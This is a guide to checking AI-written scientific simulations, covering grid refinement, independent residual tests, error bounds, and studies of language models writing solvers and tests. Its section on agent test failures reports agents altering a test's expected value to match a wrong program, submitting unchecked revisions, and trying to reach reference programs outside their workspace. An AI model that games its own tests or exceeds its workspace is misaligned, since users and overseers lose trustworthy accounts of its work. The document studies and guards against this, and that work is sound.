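In these formulas, every difference between runs counts as an effect of the grid, so Roy's rule that rounding and iteration errors should be at least 100 times smaller than the discretisation error applies here too. For the rod on 40 intervals, the discretisation error is about 0.0005, so the other errors should stay below 0.000005. The rule is strict because the formula for p divides small differences between nearly equal numbers. If the solver stopped early and left an error of 0.0005 in the finest result, the observed order could be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.6.

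Many programs stop once an iteration changes the answer very little. Roy warns that this test is misleading when progress is slow or has stalled, because the answer then barely changes even though it is still wrong. A better measure is how well the current answer satisfies the discretised equations.

### The faulty rod code passes

Suppose the user does not know the exact solution for the rod and runs the code on three grids. The results for the midpoint temperature are:

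| | Correct code | Faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| 10 intervals | 1.00827 | 0.99828 |
| 20 intervals | 1.00206 | 0.99214 |
| 40 intervals | 1.00051 | 0.99061 |
| Observed order | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Extrapolated value | 1.0000 | 0.9901 |
| Grid convergence index (Fₛ = 1.25) | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| True error on 40 intervals | 0.05% | 0.94% |

The faulty code's order is exactly what theory predicts, and its index is far below the specified tolerance of 0.005, but its true error is about fifteen times the index. Each of its temperatures is the correct code's temperature divided by 1.01. This factor cancels out of both formulas, so the two codes have the same order and index. A fourth grid, with 80 intervals, doesn't reveal the fault either, because the faulty code gives the value the fit predicts, 0.99023.

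Refinement alone therefore measures convergence to the solution of whatever equations the code solves. The manufactured test exposed this fault because it compared the results with a known solution, but here they can only be compared with f₀, which comes from the code itself. Song and colleagues similarly argue that conventional verification and validation assumes the input file already contains the right equations.

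Much larger mistakes also pass a refinement study. Dovelos (2026), in *Certificate-Based Verification of Pulsed Field Ablation Models*, ran one on two deliberately wrong solvers for the electrode problem. One swapped the conductivities of blood and tissue, and the other left out a factor that accounts for the electrode's round shape. Both converged at an order of about 4, one to 136.806 ohms and the other to 0.393 ohms, with tight bands around both values. In the later study, Dovelos put five one-line mistakes into a correct solver, one at a time, and all five versions converged. One of them was only 0.2% off, so a rough estimate of the answer would not have caught it.

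### Putting the answer back into the equation

To catch the fault in the rod simulation, the user needs to check the result against the specification. A short, separately written program can put the computed temperatures into the intended equation and report the residual. Physicists who simulate black holes and other strongly gravitating objects call this an independent residual test.

The word "residual" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. *Numerical Analysis for Numerical Relativists* (Choptuik, 2006) defines it as the amount by which an approximate answer fails to satisfy the discretised equations. Solvers reduce this residual to nearly zero as they iterate. The faulty rod code does so too, because it measures the residual against its own discretised equations, which contain k = 1.01. The independent test measures the residual against the equation in the specification, where k =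 1.

It should also use a different difference formula from the solver's, so that a mistake in the solver's formula cannot cancel out. For the rod, the check can use points two steps away instead of immediate neighbours:

residual = f(xᵢ) + k (uᵢ₋₂ − 2uᵢ + uᵢ₊₂) / (4h²)

The table gives the residual as a percentage of the source. In this example the percentage is the same at every point where the formula fits.

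| Intervals | Correct code | Faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.45% | 3.41% |
| 20 | 0.62% | 1.60% |
| 40 | 0.15% | 1.14% |
| 80 | 0.04% | 1.03% |

The correct code leaves a nonzero residual because the check's own formula is approximate, but this residual falls to a quarter each time the spacing halves. *Gravitational Collapse and Black Hole Formation in a Braneworld* (2015) gives the same rule for a second-order solver with a second-order check. If the solver and the check have different orders, the residual should shrink at the rate of the lower order. The faulty code's residual levels off at 0.99% of the source. According to *Nonminimally coupled topological-defect boson stars* (2015), a residual that levels off at a nonzero value means there is an error in either the solver or the check. The user can find out which by running the check on a known function, such as sin(πx).

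The test also catches the program that omitted the k′ term when the conductivity varied along the rod. On fine grids, the program's residual approaches k′u′, which for k = 1 + x/2 is half the slope of the temperature. This gives the agent a strong hint about which term is missing.

In *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026), an AI-written simulation of a gas coating a surface kept the coverage between 0 and 1 and balanced mass almost to rounding error. But an inverted density formula made the coating grow about 200 times too fast. Comparing the computed growth rate with the rate equation in a specification would probably have exposed the error at the first time step.

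When an agent writes both programs, it is hard to keep them independent. Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 completed agent runs whose solvers failed an outside evaluation. In 71 of them (28.5%), the solver and the agent's own reference calculation shared an error or an untested assumption. *AutoNumerics* (2026) describes a system that requires each generated solver to calculate and return its own residual when no exact solution is available. The faulty rod code would pass this check if it calculated the residual with its own conductivity. Calculating the residual in a spreadsheet with k = 1 from the specification avoids the problem, as it does for the heat balance.

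*Multi-band light curves from eccentric accreting supermassive black hole binaries* (2021) describes a more demanding version for gas flowing around pairs of black holes. The researchers wrote the residual program separately so that it would not share the simulation's bugs. They also chose starting conditions that had no symmetry and involved every term of the equations.

The residual does not measure errors in the boundary values. If a rod program held both ends at 0.1 instead of zero, every temperature would be 0.1 too high, but the second differences and the residual would not change. The user has to check the boundary values, and any initial values, against the specification separately.

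### From a residual to an error bound

A 1% residual does not generally mean a 1% error. For the rod, subtracting the equation for the computed temperature from the one for the true temperature shows that the error also obeys the rod equation, with the residual as its heat source. By the formula behind the specification's prediction, the error in the middle is then at most R/(8k) if the residual never exceeds R. On 40 intervals, the faulty code's residual peaks at 1.14% of π², or 0.113, so the error in the middle is at most 0.014. The true error there is 0.0094.

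Residual-based error estimates extend this idea to more complicated equations, mainly in finite-element programs. Roy explains that they originally measured the error over the whole domain. Estimating the error in one quantity, such as the temperature at a point, usually requires solving a second, related problem called the adjoint. Error estimators in general work well for smooth, linear, steady problems such as heat conduction. They are less developed for problems that change over time and less reliable for problems with shocks or complicated shapes.

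These are still estimates, partly because the computer rounds. Interval arithmetic accounts for rounding by storing a lower and an upper limit for every number, and always rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. With three decimals, 1/3 becomes the interval from 0.333 to 0.334. Multiplying it by 3 gives 0.999 to 1.002, which is certain to contain the right answer. On its own, interval arithmetic covers only rounding errors. If the faulty rod code used it, the code would return a very narrow interval around 0.99061, which does not contain the true temperature.

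A guaranteed bound on the whole error also needs a theorem that connects the error to something computable. For the rod, the error in the middle is at most R/(8k), as long as R limits the residual everywhere, not only at the grid points. The user therefore needs a smooth curve through the computed temperatures. On 40 intervals, the faulty code's temperatures lie on 0.99061 sin(πx). Putting this curve into the equation leaves a residual of at most 0.0927, so the error in the middle cannot exceed 0.0116. The same calculation for the correct code gives a limit of 0.00064, which proves that its answer meets the tolerance. The faulty code's limit is too large to show that its answer meets the tolerance, but it does not prove that the answer is wrong.

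For the heart electrode, Dovelos bounded the impedance between 93.950274 and 93.950276 ohms, using a theorem from 1947 and ball arithmetic, a form of interval arithmetic that stores each interval as a midpoint and a radius. A fast version of the calculation took about a tenth as long as the solver. A separate program can attach such a bound to every run.

The bounds for the electric field at particular places were much looser, at ±0.3% near the electrode and ±7% deeper in the tissue, compared with refinement bands of about ±0.00001%. On good grids, refinement gave narrower error estimates for these local values, but without a guarantee. The method so far covers only steady, linear conduction with rotational symmetry, and has yet to be extended to three-dimensional problems. A user with a heat-conduction or electrostatics problem might reasonably ask for a guaranteed bound, but someone simulating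 turbulent air should not expect one.

### Shocks and other jumps

Refinement and residual checks both assume a smooth solution, and a shock wave is not smooth. As in the manufactured tests, a second-order method usually falls to first order there. At a jump that the flow merely carries along, such as the boundary between two gases, Phillips and Roy expect an order of only two-thirds. A user who assumes second order near a shock divides the change from the last refinement by 3 instead of 1, and so underestimates the error by a factor of three.

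If the flow contains a shock, the user can refine the grid and estimate the error in a quantity summed over the whole flow, such as the total drag on a wing. The NPARC Alliance considers Richardson extrapolation invalid close to a shock but thinks it still applies to such totals. The user should calculate the order of convergence from three grids rather than assume it, and multiply the error estimate by a safety factor of 3.

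The residual program can still check the smooth regions on either side of a jump. At the jump, the derivatives in the equation do not exist, but the conservation laws hold. For example, in a rod made of two metals at steady state, the equation must hold within each metal, and the heat flowing into the joint must equal the heat flowing out, with each flow calculated from that metal's conductivity in the specification.

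### Grids that are too coarse

A simple ratio shows when the grids are not fine enough for the theory:

R = (f₂ − f₁)/(f₃ − f₂)

If R is between 0 and 1, each refinement changes the answer in the same direction as the one before, but by less, as it should. If R is negative, the answer swings back and forth, and the formula for p fails because it would take the logarithm of a negative number. If R is greater than 1, the changes grow with each refinement. For the rod, R is 0.25.

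Dovelos's electrode has a sharp edge where the electric field is infinite in theory. On grids with uniform spacing near the edge, the second refinement changed the local field 5.2 times as much as the first. Applying the index anyway gave a band of ±0.33%, which did not contain the true value. Roy warns that no safety factor is sure to be large enough outside the asymptotic range. Dovelos fixed the problem by concentrating grid points around the electrode's corners, and the results then converged at an order of about 4. A user who doesn't know where a solution changes sharply can ask for a plot of the difference between the solutions on two grids, which will usually show where more points are needed.

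A user who can't run a finer grid can still report how sensitive the answer is to the grid. *Surface-access limitation in catalytic porous monoliths* (2026) does this for a simulation of gas reacting inside a porous catalyst. One result changed more between the medium and fine grids (0.0037) than between the coarse and medium ones (0.0009), so the study treats the index as a measure of grid sensitivity rather than a rigorous error estimate.

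Averages often change more smoothly than values at single points as the grid is refined. *Numerical error analysis of EMC3-EIRENE simulations in the HSX stellarator* (2026) examines a program that simulates hot plasma in a fusion device. Local values along the magnetic field oscillated from grid to grid, partly because the study refined the grid in only two of its three directions. The oscillation ruled out Richardson extrapolation for these values, so the study applied it to averaged plasma quantities instead.

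### Stiff equations and unsuitable solvers

An equation is stiff if it contains processes with very different speeds and the fast ones limit the time step long after they have stopped noticeably affecting the solution. Explicit solvers, which calculate the next state directly from the current one, can become unstable on such equations. Implicit solvers have to solve an equation for the next state, which takes more computation per step but usually stays stable.

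Heat conduction becomes stiff on fine grids. If the rod's temperature changes over time, with k and the heat capacity both 1, the simplest explicit method is stable only for time steps up to h²/2, where h is the grid spacing. The limit is 0.00031 with 40 intervals and 0.00008 with 80. A refinement study that halves the spacing but keeps the same time step can therefore make a stable run unstable and its results meaningless, and the user might wrongly blame the equations.

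*SciML Agents* (Gaonkar, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models choose a suitable solver, using problems that look stiff because of their large coefficients but simplify to ones that are not. On the trigonometric problems, GPT-4.1 chose correctly 21.7% of the time with a minimal prompt and 100% of the time when told to simplify first. A small model, Qwen3 8B, scored 100% on all three problem types with its reasoning mode on. Current models are stronger, but an explicit solver was always the right choice in this test, so a model that never recognised stiffness would also have scored 100%.

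The user can check the choice of solver without knowing whether the equations are stiff. In SciPy, the Python library that Gaonkar and colleagues used, changing one word in the code switches from an explicit solver (`RK45`) to an implicit one (`BDF`). Both adjust their own time steps, so the user should tighten the error tolerance instead of halving the step. If the two solvers' results agree, and still agree with a tolerance ten times tighter, the choice of solver is probably not causing a significant error, though the equation itself could still be wrong.

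### Chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, such as turbulent air, tiny differences grow until two runs differ completely in detail. Refining the grid introduces such differences, so the velocity at a given point and time never converges, even if the code is correct. Averages over a long run can still converge, and these are usually what the user wants.

An average has a sampling error as well as a discretisation error, because the run is finite. If the samples are independent, the sampling error shrinks with the square root of their number, so halving it takes a run four times as long. Successive snapshots of a flow resemble each other, so 10,000 of them may reduce the error only as much as 100 independent samples would. If the averages on two grids differ by less than the sampling error, the observed order calculated from them is meaningless.

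*Estimating Uncertainties in Statistics Computed from DNS* (2013) provides two tools for detailed simulations of turbulence. One estimates the sampling error, allowing for the correlation between snapshots. The other estimates the error from the grid, using a statistical version of Richardson extrapolation that accounts for the sampling error. This second tool failed for some quantities, and the paper gives no confident error estimate for them. A user without these tools can split each run into several long blocks and compare the block averages. If the averages within one run differ as much as the results from different grids, the runs are too short to show the effect of the grid.

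### Runs too costly to refine

Halving the spacing and the time step of a three-dimensional simulation multiplies the work by about 16, so it is usually better to start with the finest run that the available computing time allows and compare it with coarser ones. Two coarser runs, each doubling the previous spacing and time step, take about 1/16 and 1/256 as much work as the finest run, adding only about 7% to the total. On regular grids, Roy recommends coarsening by removing every other grid line, which also keeps the refinement factor the same everywhere.

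The coarsest grid may then be too coarse for the theory to apply. A refinement factor of 1.5 keeps the three grids closer in resolution and adds about 24% to the computation. Roache advises against factors below 1.1, because other errors then obscure the effect of the grid.

When even one coarser run would take too much computing time or be useless, *Estimating Uncertainties in Statistics Computed from DNS* suggests studying a similar problem that needs less computation. The study measured the errors that common rules for choosing grid spacing produce in a slow channel flow, where repeated runs were practical, so that researchers could use them to estimate the errors in more demanding simulations. Applying the estimates this way requires a judgement about physics, since the more demanding problem may contain features that the simpler one lacks. The user can still do the residual check, because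 it needs only the output of the one run, as long as the program saved enough neighbouring points and time steps to calculate the derivatives.

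## Tests written by the coding model or by a second model

Most of the checks so far need extra code, such as a heat balance, a manufactured source term or a separate residual program. A user who asked an agent for the solver will usually ask a model for this code too, often the same model in the same session. The checks then depend on how well the model writes tests, which it may do poorly even if it writes good solvers.

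### Writing solvers and writing tests

Hamdi and colleagues measured both skills in November 2026, using problems from finite element analysis, in which engineers calculate how a structure deforms by dividing it into small elements. The topics of their 17 tasks include metals that harden as they deform, bending plates, rubber-like solids and vibrating blocks. Fifteen models attempted each task five times, writing the program in a single response without running any code. A program counted as correct if its output matched a reference program's on a fixed set of inputs.

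In separate trials, the models wrote tests. A test succeeded only if it accepted the reference program and rejected every faulty version the researchers had prepared for it. Without the first condition, a test that rejected every program would have succeeded.

| Model | Successful tests | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.6% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.5% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.3% | 54.1% |
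| Claude Opus 5 | 64.6% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53.2% | 82.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.9% | 87.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 36.5% | 32.9% |

Claude Fable 5.1 was the best of the 15 models at writing programs, but only half of its tests succeeded. GPT-6 Astra was the best at testing, and GPT-5.6 Luna came third, although nearly half of Luna's programs were wrong.

The gap is wider on individual tasks. When the researchers supplied the supporting functions for a plate-bending program, 14 of the 15 models wrote the rest correctly in all five trials, yet nine of the 15 never wrote a successful test for it. In another task, the models had to supply the formulas for how a bent plate's shape varies within one triangular element. Only four of the 75 attempts were correct. Seven models wrote successful tests for this task every time, but five of those seven never got the formulas right.

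That second result is encouraging for a user who cannot derive the equations, because it shows that writing a good test can be easier than writing a correct solution. But the researchers told the models what each test should examine, and deciding that is much of the work. The tests also only had to reject faults that the researchers had thought of.

### Right once or right every time

Hamdi and colleagues then let six of the models work as agents that could run and revise their code before submitting it. They report Pass@3, the probability that at least one of three attempts is correct, and Pass³, the probability that all three are.

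Suppose a model solves a task in three of five trials, so the chance that a single attempt succeeds is 60%. There are ten ways to pick three of the five trials. Every pick includes at least one success, because there are only two failures, so Pass@3 is 100%. Only one pick consists entirely of successes, so Pass³ is 10%.

Claude Opus 5, in a minimal set-up called SimpleAgent, solved 96.5% of tasks at least once in three attempts (Pass@3), but only 77.1% in all three (Pass³). No combination of the six models and two agent set-ups had a Pass³ above 78.8%. The gap was similar on an earlier, easier version of the benchmark. *FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro solved 30 of 33 introductory tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 26 in all five.

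For someone who asks for one program, the relevant figure is the success rate of a single attempt, which was 85.9% for Opus 5 in this set-up. The 96.5% figure is useful only to someone who can tell which of three programs is correct.

Comparing several attempts can still reveal errors. If three fresh sessions produce solvers whose answers disagree by more than the discretisation error, at least one solver is wrong. This costs little, since the 85 runs of Opus 5 came to $38.54, or about 45 cents each. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the failures were concentrated in a few hard tasks. Three attempts in a row all failed 3.5% of the time, compared with the 0.3% expected if failures had been independent and equally likely on every task.

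### How wrong programs passed their own tests

The agents submitted 926 programs, and 249 were wrong. In all 249 cases, the agent had first run some checks of its own. Hamdi and colleagues sorted the weaknesses in these checks into six kinds, and a single run could show several.

Thin test coverage was the most common problem, occurring in 73.1% of the wrong submissions. GPT-5.6 Sol tested a solver for vibrating solids only on a cube aligned with the coordinate axes. The solver passed, then failed the outside evaluation on a distorted mesh. Similarly, the rod code without the k′ term passes every test with a constant conductivity.

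Almost as many, 70.3%, relied on generic checks. On the same vibration problem, GLM-5.2 checked that a matrix was symmetric, that the solid responded correctly when moved as a whole, and that a volume factor was right for a unit cube. It treated these results as confirmation of the whole formulation, but the solver also failed on the distorted mesh. The faulty rod code would pass similar tests, since its temperatures are symmetric and stay above zero.

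In 28.5% of cases, the program and its expected results shared an error or an untested assumption. Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter for a hardening metal and used the same misinterpretation to calculate the expected results. The program passed all of Kimi K3's own tests but failed four of the five outside checks.

In 12.0% of cases, the agent altered a test or reinterpreted its result instead of correcting the program. One of Kimi K3's tests had the correct stress, but when its program gave a different value, Kimi K3 replaced the correct stress with a calculation that matched the program. For the rod, a smaller change is enough to make the faulty code pass. On 40 intervals, the code's midpoint temperature is off by 0.0094, so the test only needs its tolerance raised from 0.005 to 0.01.

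In 6.0% of cases, the agent changed the program after testing and submitted the new version without checking it. GPT-5.6 Luna did this to a program that adds up a metal's permanent deformation. The total can only grow, but the revised program produced negative values.

The remaining kind, at 4.4%, was a tolerance too loose to detect anything. In one of Luna's tests, the permitted error was larger than the displacement, so a solver that always returned zero would have passed. The submitted solver failed all six outside checks.

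These percentages cover only the wrong submissions. Nobody counted how often agents that submitted correct programs had tested them just as thinly, so the percentages don't show how much each weakness raises the risk of a wrong submission. AI models also sorted the cases. Three agreed completely on 104 of the 249, and a fourth decided the rest.

Poor self-checking also occurs outside engineering code. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports on a study that found integrity defects in 114 of 135 papers written by AI agents. Hamdi and colleagues cite the same study's finding that agents accept limited checks as evidence that they have met broader requirements.

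### A separate tester

Hamdi and colleagues then tried splitting the work between two agents, a coder and a tester. Both receive the specification, but neither sees the other's conversation. The coder may run its program at most three times before handing over a version. The tester receives that version in compiled form, without the source code, and writes tests from the specification.

The tester keeps its tests and reruns them on every new version. It sends the coder written comments and the names of the failed tests, but not the tests, which makes it harder for the coder to write code that merely passes them. Only the tester can submit the program, and only when every test passes, so untested revisions can no longer be submitted. The tester can still rewrite or remove its own tests, so it could weaken one that a correct program should pass.

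Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra took both roles in turn:

| Arrangement | Correct, out of 85 | Pass@3 | Pass³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra alone, single response | 70 | 93.5% | 68.8% |
| Fable alone, single response | 74 | 93.5% | 79.4% |
| Astra codes, Fable tests | 79 | 97.6% | 88.8% |
| Fable codes, Astra tests | 75 | 91.8% | 84.7% |

The 88.8% is the highest Pass³ in the study. One run with Fable as the coder shows how the tester can help. The task was to calculate how a rubber-like solid deforms under large loads. Fable's first version reproduced an exact solution for uniform stretching to about eleven decimal places. Astra tested it with other loads and meshes, and the code failed seven of the 15 tests. Fable corrected one calculation in response to Astra's comments, which reduced the failures to four.

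Astra then moved the whole boundary sideways by the same amount. Every point inside should have moved with it, but one did not. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative and corrected it, and the third version passed all 27 of Astra's tests at that point, as well as the outside evaluation. Moving a whole object is a generic check that a user who knew nothing about the method could have asked for. Such checks do find mistakes, but passing them is only weak evidence that the code is correct.

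It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from having a second model. Fable and Astra could not run code when working alone, and the study did not test either as a single agent that could run and revise its own code. Doing so might have produced some of the gain without a tester. Hamdi and colleagues call the experiment exploratory and want a comparison in which both arrangements use the same amount of computing. The better pairing cost $65.72 for its 85 runs.

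The test-writing scores also did not predict which model was the better tester. The pairing with Fable as the tester did better, although Astra had a far higher test-writing score. The two pairings differed by only four programs out of 85, so chance may explain the difference.

### How independent two models are

A tester that makes the same mistakes as the coder adds little. The chance that a wrong program gets through is

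P(wrong and missed) = P(wrong) × P(missed, given that it is wrong)

The share of programs that are wrong but still approved depends on how often the tester misses the faults that this particular coder makes. Suppose 10% of the coder's programs are wrong and the tester misses 20% of faults in general. If the tester finds the same problems difficult as the coder and misses 60% of the coder's faults, 6% of the programs will be wrong and approved, rather than the 2% calculated from the general miss rate.

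The results of Hamdi and colleagues suggest that testing by a second model helps little on problems that both models find hard. When Astra coded and Fable tested, Fable approved all six of Astra's wrong programs, which came from two tasks: the triangular-element formulas and the plate-bending program without any supporting functions. Working alone, Astra had failed seven of its ten attempts at those two tasks and Fable had failed eight. With Fable testing, Astra still failed six. On the other 15 tasks, Astra had failed eight times alone but never failed with Fable testing. These results cover one pair of models and a small number of runs, but they should concern users who cannot judge how hard a problem is.

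Human programmers also tend to make mistakes that overlap, even when they work separately. Engineers had hoped to make critical software reliable by having several people write it independently and using the majority's output. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification. The program decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent, and eight failed together on two of those inputs.

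Language models have more in common than those students did, since their developers train them on much of the same public text. In 2025, Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. The study tested older models on exam questions, and nobody seems to have measured how similar the errors are between solvers and their tests.

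A tester from another company is therefore probably better than a second session with the same model, but it is less independent than a textbook. The material the user gives the tester may matter as much as the choice of model. The tester should get the user's own specification rather than the coder's summary, because a summary can pass on the coder's misunderstanding. The user can also ask each model separately for the meaning and unit of every parameter before either writes anything, then compare the two lists. That comparison might have revealed Kimi K3's misread parameter. If both models misread it in the same way, only checking the lists against the specification would reveal the mistake.

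### Judging a simulation from pictures

Some systems have a model look at the simulation's output instead of testing the numbers. *Perceptual Self-Reflection in Agentic Physics Simulation Code Generation* (Shende and Camburn, 2026) describes one that turns a request in ordinary language into an animation. It captures eight frames at equal intervals and sends them to Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a list of criteria, such as whether a wave travels smoothly from left to right. The model marks each criterion as passed, failed or uncertain. If too many fail, the system revises the program or its technical requirements.

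Shende and Camburn chose pictures partly because they kept failing to extract numbers, for instance when a program stored its results in an unexpected format. They report that most of their test scenarios reached the target accuracy, at about 20 cents per animation. Pictures are good for catching gross errors, such as a wave that moves the wrong way. They would probably also have shown the oversized simulation cell in the LAMMPS example.

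A plot of the faulty rod's temperatures would not reveal the error. The temperatures are the correct ones divided by 1.01, and plotting software normally scales the vertical axis to fit the data, so the curve would look identical to the correct one except for slightly different numbers along the axis. Even with a fixed axis from 0 to 1 on a plot 400 pixels high, the peak would be only four pixels too low. Checking one of the example criteria, whether colliding particles conserve momentum, also requires arithmetic. A plot of the residual on three grids would be much more informative than a plot of the temperature.

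The system also rescales quantities such as speeds and frequencies to make them easy to see, so a pass is weak evidence about a run with the user's own values. More generally, an agent that can look at a picture may not do so. Huang (2026), in *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale*, inspected 61 sessions in which agents drew figures and found none in which the agent opened a figure, noticed a problem and redrew it.

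### Re-running published calculations

Huang mainly tests whether agents can check published work by repeating it. Agents running Claude Opus 4.6 each received one of 111 papers that had used Quantum ESPRESSO, a program that calculates the properties of materials from quantum mechanics. Each agent read its paper, planned the calculations, ran them within two to four hours and compared its results with the published ones. The agents reproduced 75.8% of 571 published numbers to within 5%.

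Although not instructed to criticize, the agents raised substantive concerns about the methods of 47 papers. Of the 88 concerns, 85 arose only after the agent had run a calculation. In one case, an agent calculated the splitting of two energy levels in tungsten disulfide as 429 millielectronvolts, while the paper gave 571 and experiments give 400 to 410. The same agent had matched the paper's figure for a related material to within 2%, which made a mistake in its own set-up less likely.

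The finding fits Roache's view that reading code does not verify it, and a user who wants a second model's opinion should have it run the program. The figure of 85 out of 88 probably overstates the limits of reading, though, because the agents' task was to reproduce the papers and nobody told them to look for faults while reading. Models that look for faults can find them by reading alone. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker based on GPT-5 that reads published AI papers and proposed correct fixes for 75.8% of the mistakes it identified.

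Two agents do not always notice the same things. Huang had 12 papers checked again on a second machine, and the two runs raised the same kind of concerns for only seven of them. Rerunning a calculation in the program that produced it also repeats any faults in that program. If a user's solver mistakenly uses k = 1.01, an agent that reruns it will get 0.99061 again, so the second calculation has to start from the specification.

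### False alarms

A checker can also report errors that are not there. In November 2026, Casey Handmer announced that an audit using Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) replied that many of these were the AI's errors, and that people were now spending time correcting the audit.

Most of the 50,000 audited papers mentioned in the announcement got only a shallow screening for problems such as plagiarism, retractions and leftover chatbot text, which found very little. The 872 errors came from a closer look at 659 papers, an average of 1.3 major errors each. Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to examine some of the errors in papers Torrey knew.

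The first error on the list concerned a simulation of how the chemical make-up of galaxies changes over time. According to the audit, the simulation agreed with observations only because its authors had mixed several ways of calibrating the data. Torrey, who co-wrote one of the papers that the audit cited against the claim of agreement, thought that "agreed" was perhaps generous but that the evidence supported it, so it was not an error. The audit's corrected version relied on a single calibration, which Torrey said astronomers generally avoid because individual calibrations are known to be uncertain.

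Durrett's examples are not a random sample, so they cannot be used to estimate the whole list's false-alarm rate. Other audits have gone better. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) had AI check a few dozen mathematics papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five, including one by Castillo-Ramirez, who checked all five and confirmed every mistake. Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026) also describes the technology as good at finding faults in decades-old papers.

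The kind of claim may explain part of the difference. Whether a proof describes a set correctly has a definite answer, while whether a simulation "agrees" with scattered observations depends on what astronomers consider good agreement. Another item on the astrophysics list was more like the mathematical ones. According to this item, a method for spreading an exploding star's momentum over its surroundings does not conserve momentum exactly, contrary to the original claim. Anyone who can run the method can check this by adding up the momentum before and after.

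False alarms also add up when a checker examines many statements that are mostly right. Suppose a model reviews 100 statements about a simulation, of which two are wrong. If it finds both and also flags 5% of the correct ones, the user receives about seven warnings, and five are false. Checkers do reject good work, and *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* lists grader errors among the reasons physics benchmarks understate what models can do.

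A false alarm is dangerous for a simulation's user because an agent may "repair" a correct program in response. For example, the correct rod code fails a test that uses only a 10-interval grid, because the grid is too coarse.

The user should therefore ask for every warning as a test that gives the input, the expected value, the source of that value and the program's result. The user can then often check the warning with a spreadsheet or by rerunning the simulation on a finer grid. If a warning cannot be written as a test, perhaps because it concerns the choice of physical model, the user probably needs a specialist.

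### Rules the user can enforce

None of these rules requires reading the solver.

1. Have the tests written before the solver exists. A second model, in a new session, should write them from the specification alone. Save them where the coding agent can neither read nor change them. In preliminary runs by Hamdi and colleagues, there were attempts to find the reference programs outside the agents' workspace, so an instruction not to look is not enough.

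2. Ask where each expected value comes from. A formula, a book or a hand calculation will do. The solver's own output will not, and neither will a constant that the test imports from the solver's files.

3. Test the tests on a broken program. Ask for a copy of the solver with one coefficient changed by 1%, and run the tests on that. With the faulty rod code, this would raise the conductivity from 1.01 to 1.0201. If the tests check only for symmetry, a lower bound and a heat balance with the code's own conductivity, the altered copy will pass, and the user learns that they cannot detect an error of this size. The user does not need to know the right conductivity to find this out. Do the same for each important coefficient and term.

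4. Ask for numbers as well as verdicts. If a report gives the expected value, the computed value and the tolerance side by side, anyone can see when the permitted error is larger than the quantity itself.

5. Keep every test. If the agent wants to change or delete one, it should give its reason and evidence from outside the solver, and the old version should stay on file.

6. Use exactly the version that passed. On a Linux computer, the command `sha256sum solver.py` prints a fingerprint of the file, 64 characters long, that changes if anyone alters even one character. Record it when the saved tests pass, and compare it again just before the real run. If the fingerprints differ, run all the tests again, however small the agent says the change was. A plain script should do the comparing, so that the final verdict does not come from a model.

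## Fixed automatic checkers and training against them

The tests a model writes for a single program can vary in quality between sessions. People can instead prepare checks once, test them on programs known to be right or wrong, and run them unchanged on every new program.

### Written rules and ready-made checks

Ning, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rules to Tools*, tested whether ready-made checks help agents more than the same requirements in writing. The agents had to repair programs that had failed tasks from the SciCode benchmark. Two groups of agents received the same faulty programs, budget and written rules, which included test inputs and tolerances, and could run their own Python code. One group also received a program that applied the rules.

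| Tasks | Repaired with written rules | Repaired with rules and checks |
|---|---|---|
| First 8 | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Next 7 | 13 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Separate group of 12 | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

On the first 15 tasks, 26 of 30 repairs succeeded with rules alone and 29 of 30 with the checks. The difference could easily be due to chance. For the first eight tasks, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 12.5 percentage points worse with the checks to 43.75 points better. Across all 15, results were better with the checks on three tasks, better with rules alone on one, and tied on eleven.

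On two of the three tasks that favoured the checks, the checks had not flagged the faulty program, so any benefit there must have been indirect, perhaps because the agents tested more. All 15 starting programs were wrong, and the checks flagged only three. Ning and colleagues had tested the checks for the second set of tasks beforehand. The checks accepted every correct program and caught all seven planted faults, but flagged only one of the seven programs with real faults. Catching planted faults is therefore only a minimum requirement for a set of tests.

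Preparation does allow more careful checks. A matrix that rotates in the wrong direction still preserves lengths, so it would pass the check that exposed SciCode's faulty rotation formula. Ning and colleagues' check catches the reversal by rotating a known field and comparing its values in four directions. Preparing such a check takes time, though they did not record how much. It may be worthwhile for a laboratory that solves the same equations every week, but much less so for someone with one simulation to run.

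### The Judge Agent

Yang (2026), in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, describes a more ambitious system. A model turns a request in ordinary language into a file called spec.md, which has almost the same entries as the rod's specification. Before any solver runs, the Judge Agent makes five checks:

1. The units agree.
2. The boundary and initial conditions are compatible.
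3. The problem has exactly one solution, small changes in the data change it only slightly, and the chosen method is stable.
4. The system has classified the problem correctly.
5. The requested accuracy is affordable.

If a check fails, the system redesigns the simulation up to three times or rejects the request. After the run, the Judge examines the residual, conservation laws, symmetry and physical limits.

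Twelve outside scientists each submitted six problems they had already solved. The system succeeded on 64 of the 72 (89%), compared with 53% without the Judge. Of the other eight, the Judge correctly rejected three as ill-posed, and only one ended in a wrong answer.

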